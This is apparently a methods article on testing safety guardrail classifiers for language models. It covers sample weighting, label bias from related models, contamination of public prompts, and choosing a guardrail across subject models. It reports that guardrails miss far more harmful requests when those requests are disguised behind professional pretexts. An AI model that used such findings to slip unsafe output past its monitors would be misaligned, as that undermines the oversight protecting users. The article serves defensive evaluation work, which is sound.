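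Labelling 41,000 responses to test guardrails on a very safe model would be expensive. It is cheaper to label every response that a guardrail flags, which should include most of the unsafe ones, and only a sample of the rest. This uneven sampling biases the results unless the researcher weights each labelled response by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a model gives 40,000 responses, of which 400 are unsafe, and the guardrail flags 2,000. People label all the flagged responses and one in 20 of the other 38,000, so each labelled response from the second group gets a weight of 20.

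| | All 40,000 responses | The 3,900 labelled, unweighted | The 3,900 labelled, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Unsafe, let through | 80 | 4 | 80 |
| Safe, flagged | 1,680 | 1,680 | 1,680 |
| Safe, let through | 37,920 | 1,896 | 37,920 |
| Recall | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| FPR | 4.2% | 47% | 4.2% |

Without sample weights, the guardrail appears to catch almost every unsafe response, because the labelled sample leaves out most of its misses. It also appears to flag nearly half of all safe responses.

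Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise, because the recall estimate depends on the four unsafe responses that people found in the sample of 1,900. If they had happened to find two, the estimate would be 89%, and if they had found seven, it would be 70%. Sampling more heavily from responses that scored just below the threshold, or that another guardrail flagged, would reduce the noise if those groups contain most of the misses.

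Every response must have some chance of being selected for human labelling. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that one judge had flagged, so no reweighting of those labels could recover the error rates on the unflagged responses.

### Prompts that a guardrail has seen before

Public prompts are convenient for a crossed test, but guardrail developers may have trained on them. Young compared guardrails' accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with their accuracy on 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts hid a harmful request behind a professional pretext, such as a supplier asking how to get into a company's vendor database. The table shows the nine guardrails for which the paper reports both figures.

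| Guardrail | Public prompts (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Qwen3Guard drops from first to fifth, and Llama Guard 3 1B rises from sixth to first. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.1.

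Part of this change comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, against 93% of the new ones, which lowers the accuracy of any guardrail that rarely flags prompts. On the public set, Llama Guard 3's 8B version allowed 97% of harmless prompts but blocked only 22% of harmful ones. With the same error rates on the new set, its accuracy would have fallen from 51% to about 27%, so the mix explains nearly all of its drop. The mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop, because that guardrail was about equally accurate on harmless and harmful public prompts.

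The new prompts were also harder by design, and Young acknowledges that the results do not prove that any guardrail was trained on the public ones. A fairer test would compare public prompts with new ones of the same type and difficulty. The new set is small, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 points.

These were prompts without responses, but familiar prompts could also distort a test of responses. A guardrail that recognises a harmful prompt may flag any response to it, so its recall would look high and steady across subject models. The subject models may also have trained on the public prompts and learned to refuse them, which would leave fewer unsafe responses to test. A researcher could include new prompts in the crossed test and report those results separately, to see whether the guardrails' error rates or ranking change.

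### Who makes the reference labels?

Labels from a language model can be biased in favor of a related subject model or guardrail. In C-SafeQA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the three models that first labelled the responses, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the four subject models. If a labelling model marks unsafe answers from its own family as safe, a guardrail that correctly flags those answers will have extra false positives on that family alone. A guardrail trained on the labelling model's verdicts may make the same mistakes, which would then be scored as correct.

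Adding a second language model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Safety-Flag* had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 items from the Aegis dataset. The two models agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, but less with the dataset's labels, with kappas of 0.68 and 0.61. Either the dataset's labels are poor or the two models apply a similar standard for what is unsafe that differs from the labellers' standard.

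Human labels have errors too. In the larger version of BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed on whether an exchange was safe 82% of the time. Label errors can make measured recall depend on how common unsafe responses are, which can create an apparent difference between subject models even if the labellers treat all models alike. Suppose they mislabel 5% of safe responses as unsafe and make no other mistakes. A perfect guardrail would pass those responses, which would count as misses, so its measured recall would be 89% on Kimi-K2.5 but 71% on Qwen3.5, where truly unsafe responses are rarer.

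A researcher can check for these problems by having several people relabel a random sample of responses from each subject model. This estimates the labelling error for each model, which matters more here than the overall error. If language models do most of the labelling, the researcher can also leave out any that are related to a subject model or guardrail and see whether the ranking changes.

### Choosing a guardrail for an unknown model

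Even a good test covers only the models that exist when the researcher runs it. An operator who expects to replace the subject model can choose the guardrail with the best average result across the tested models, choose the one with the best worst-case result, or retest the guardrails at each replacement.

The first two rules can lead to different choices. Across the ten subject models in Liu and colleagues' table, Llama Guard 3 has a higher average F1 than Llama Guard 2 (79.9% against 78.2%). But Llama Guard 3's lowest score is 60.0%, on Llama 2, while Llama Guard 2 never scores below 70.0%.

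The average suits a service that runs many models at once, because a weak result on one of them affects only part of the traffic. The operator can weight each model by its expected use. It is also better to average the cost of errors than F1, since the two can point to different choices. In one example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), the threshold with the highest F1 also had the highest cost of the options compared. *Safety-Flag* uses the formula

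cost = (1 − p) × FPR + p × λ × (1 − recall)

where p is prevalence and λ is how many false alarms one missed unsafe item is worth. With λ = 1 and a prevalence of 5% or less, the cheapest of its general-purpose classifiers is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items but rarely raises false alarms. At 5%, though, its cost is 0.12, while flagging nothing at all would cost 0.05. An operator who thinks a guardrail is worth running at that prevalence must therefore have a higher λ in mind, and at λ = 10 OLMo costs more than several of the others.

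The worst case is a better guide for a service that runs one model at a time and can't accept a long period of poor screening. However, the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If a guardrail's true recall were 80% on all ten models and each estimate used 384 unsafe responses, the lowest estimate would average about 77%. The problem is far worse with Liu and colleagues' much smaller samples. A new model can also be harder to screen than any model in the test. The chance of this would be about one in eleven if the new model were like a random draw from the same population as the first ten, and it may well be higher for a new kind of model.

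Retesting avoids guessing about the new model. The operator can reuse the prompts but must label new responses each time, because the new model writes different ones. For a model like Kimi-K2.5 or Qwen3.5, measuring a recall near 80% to within 4 points takes between 1,350 and 3,470 labelled responses. If the current guardrail does worse on the new model, resetting its threshold may be enough. Switching to another guardrail makes sense only if its lead is larger than the uncertainty in the comparison.

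Retesting is the best option for operators who control when the model is replaced, since they can keep the old one running until the labels are ready. Operators whose provider may update the model without notice don't have that option, so they have more reason to choose a guardrail by its worst result across as varied a set of subject models as they can test.
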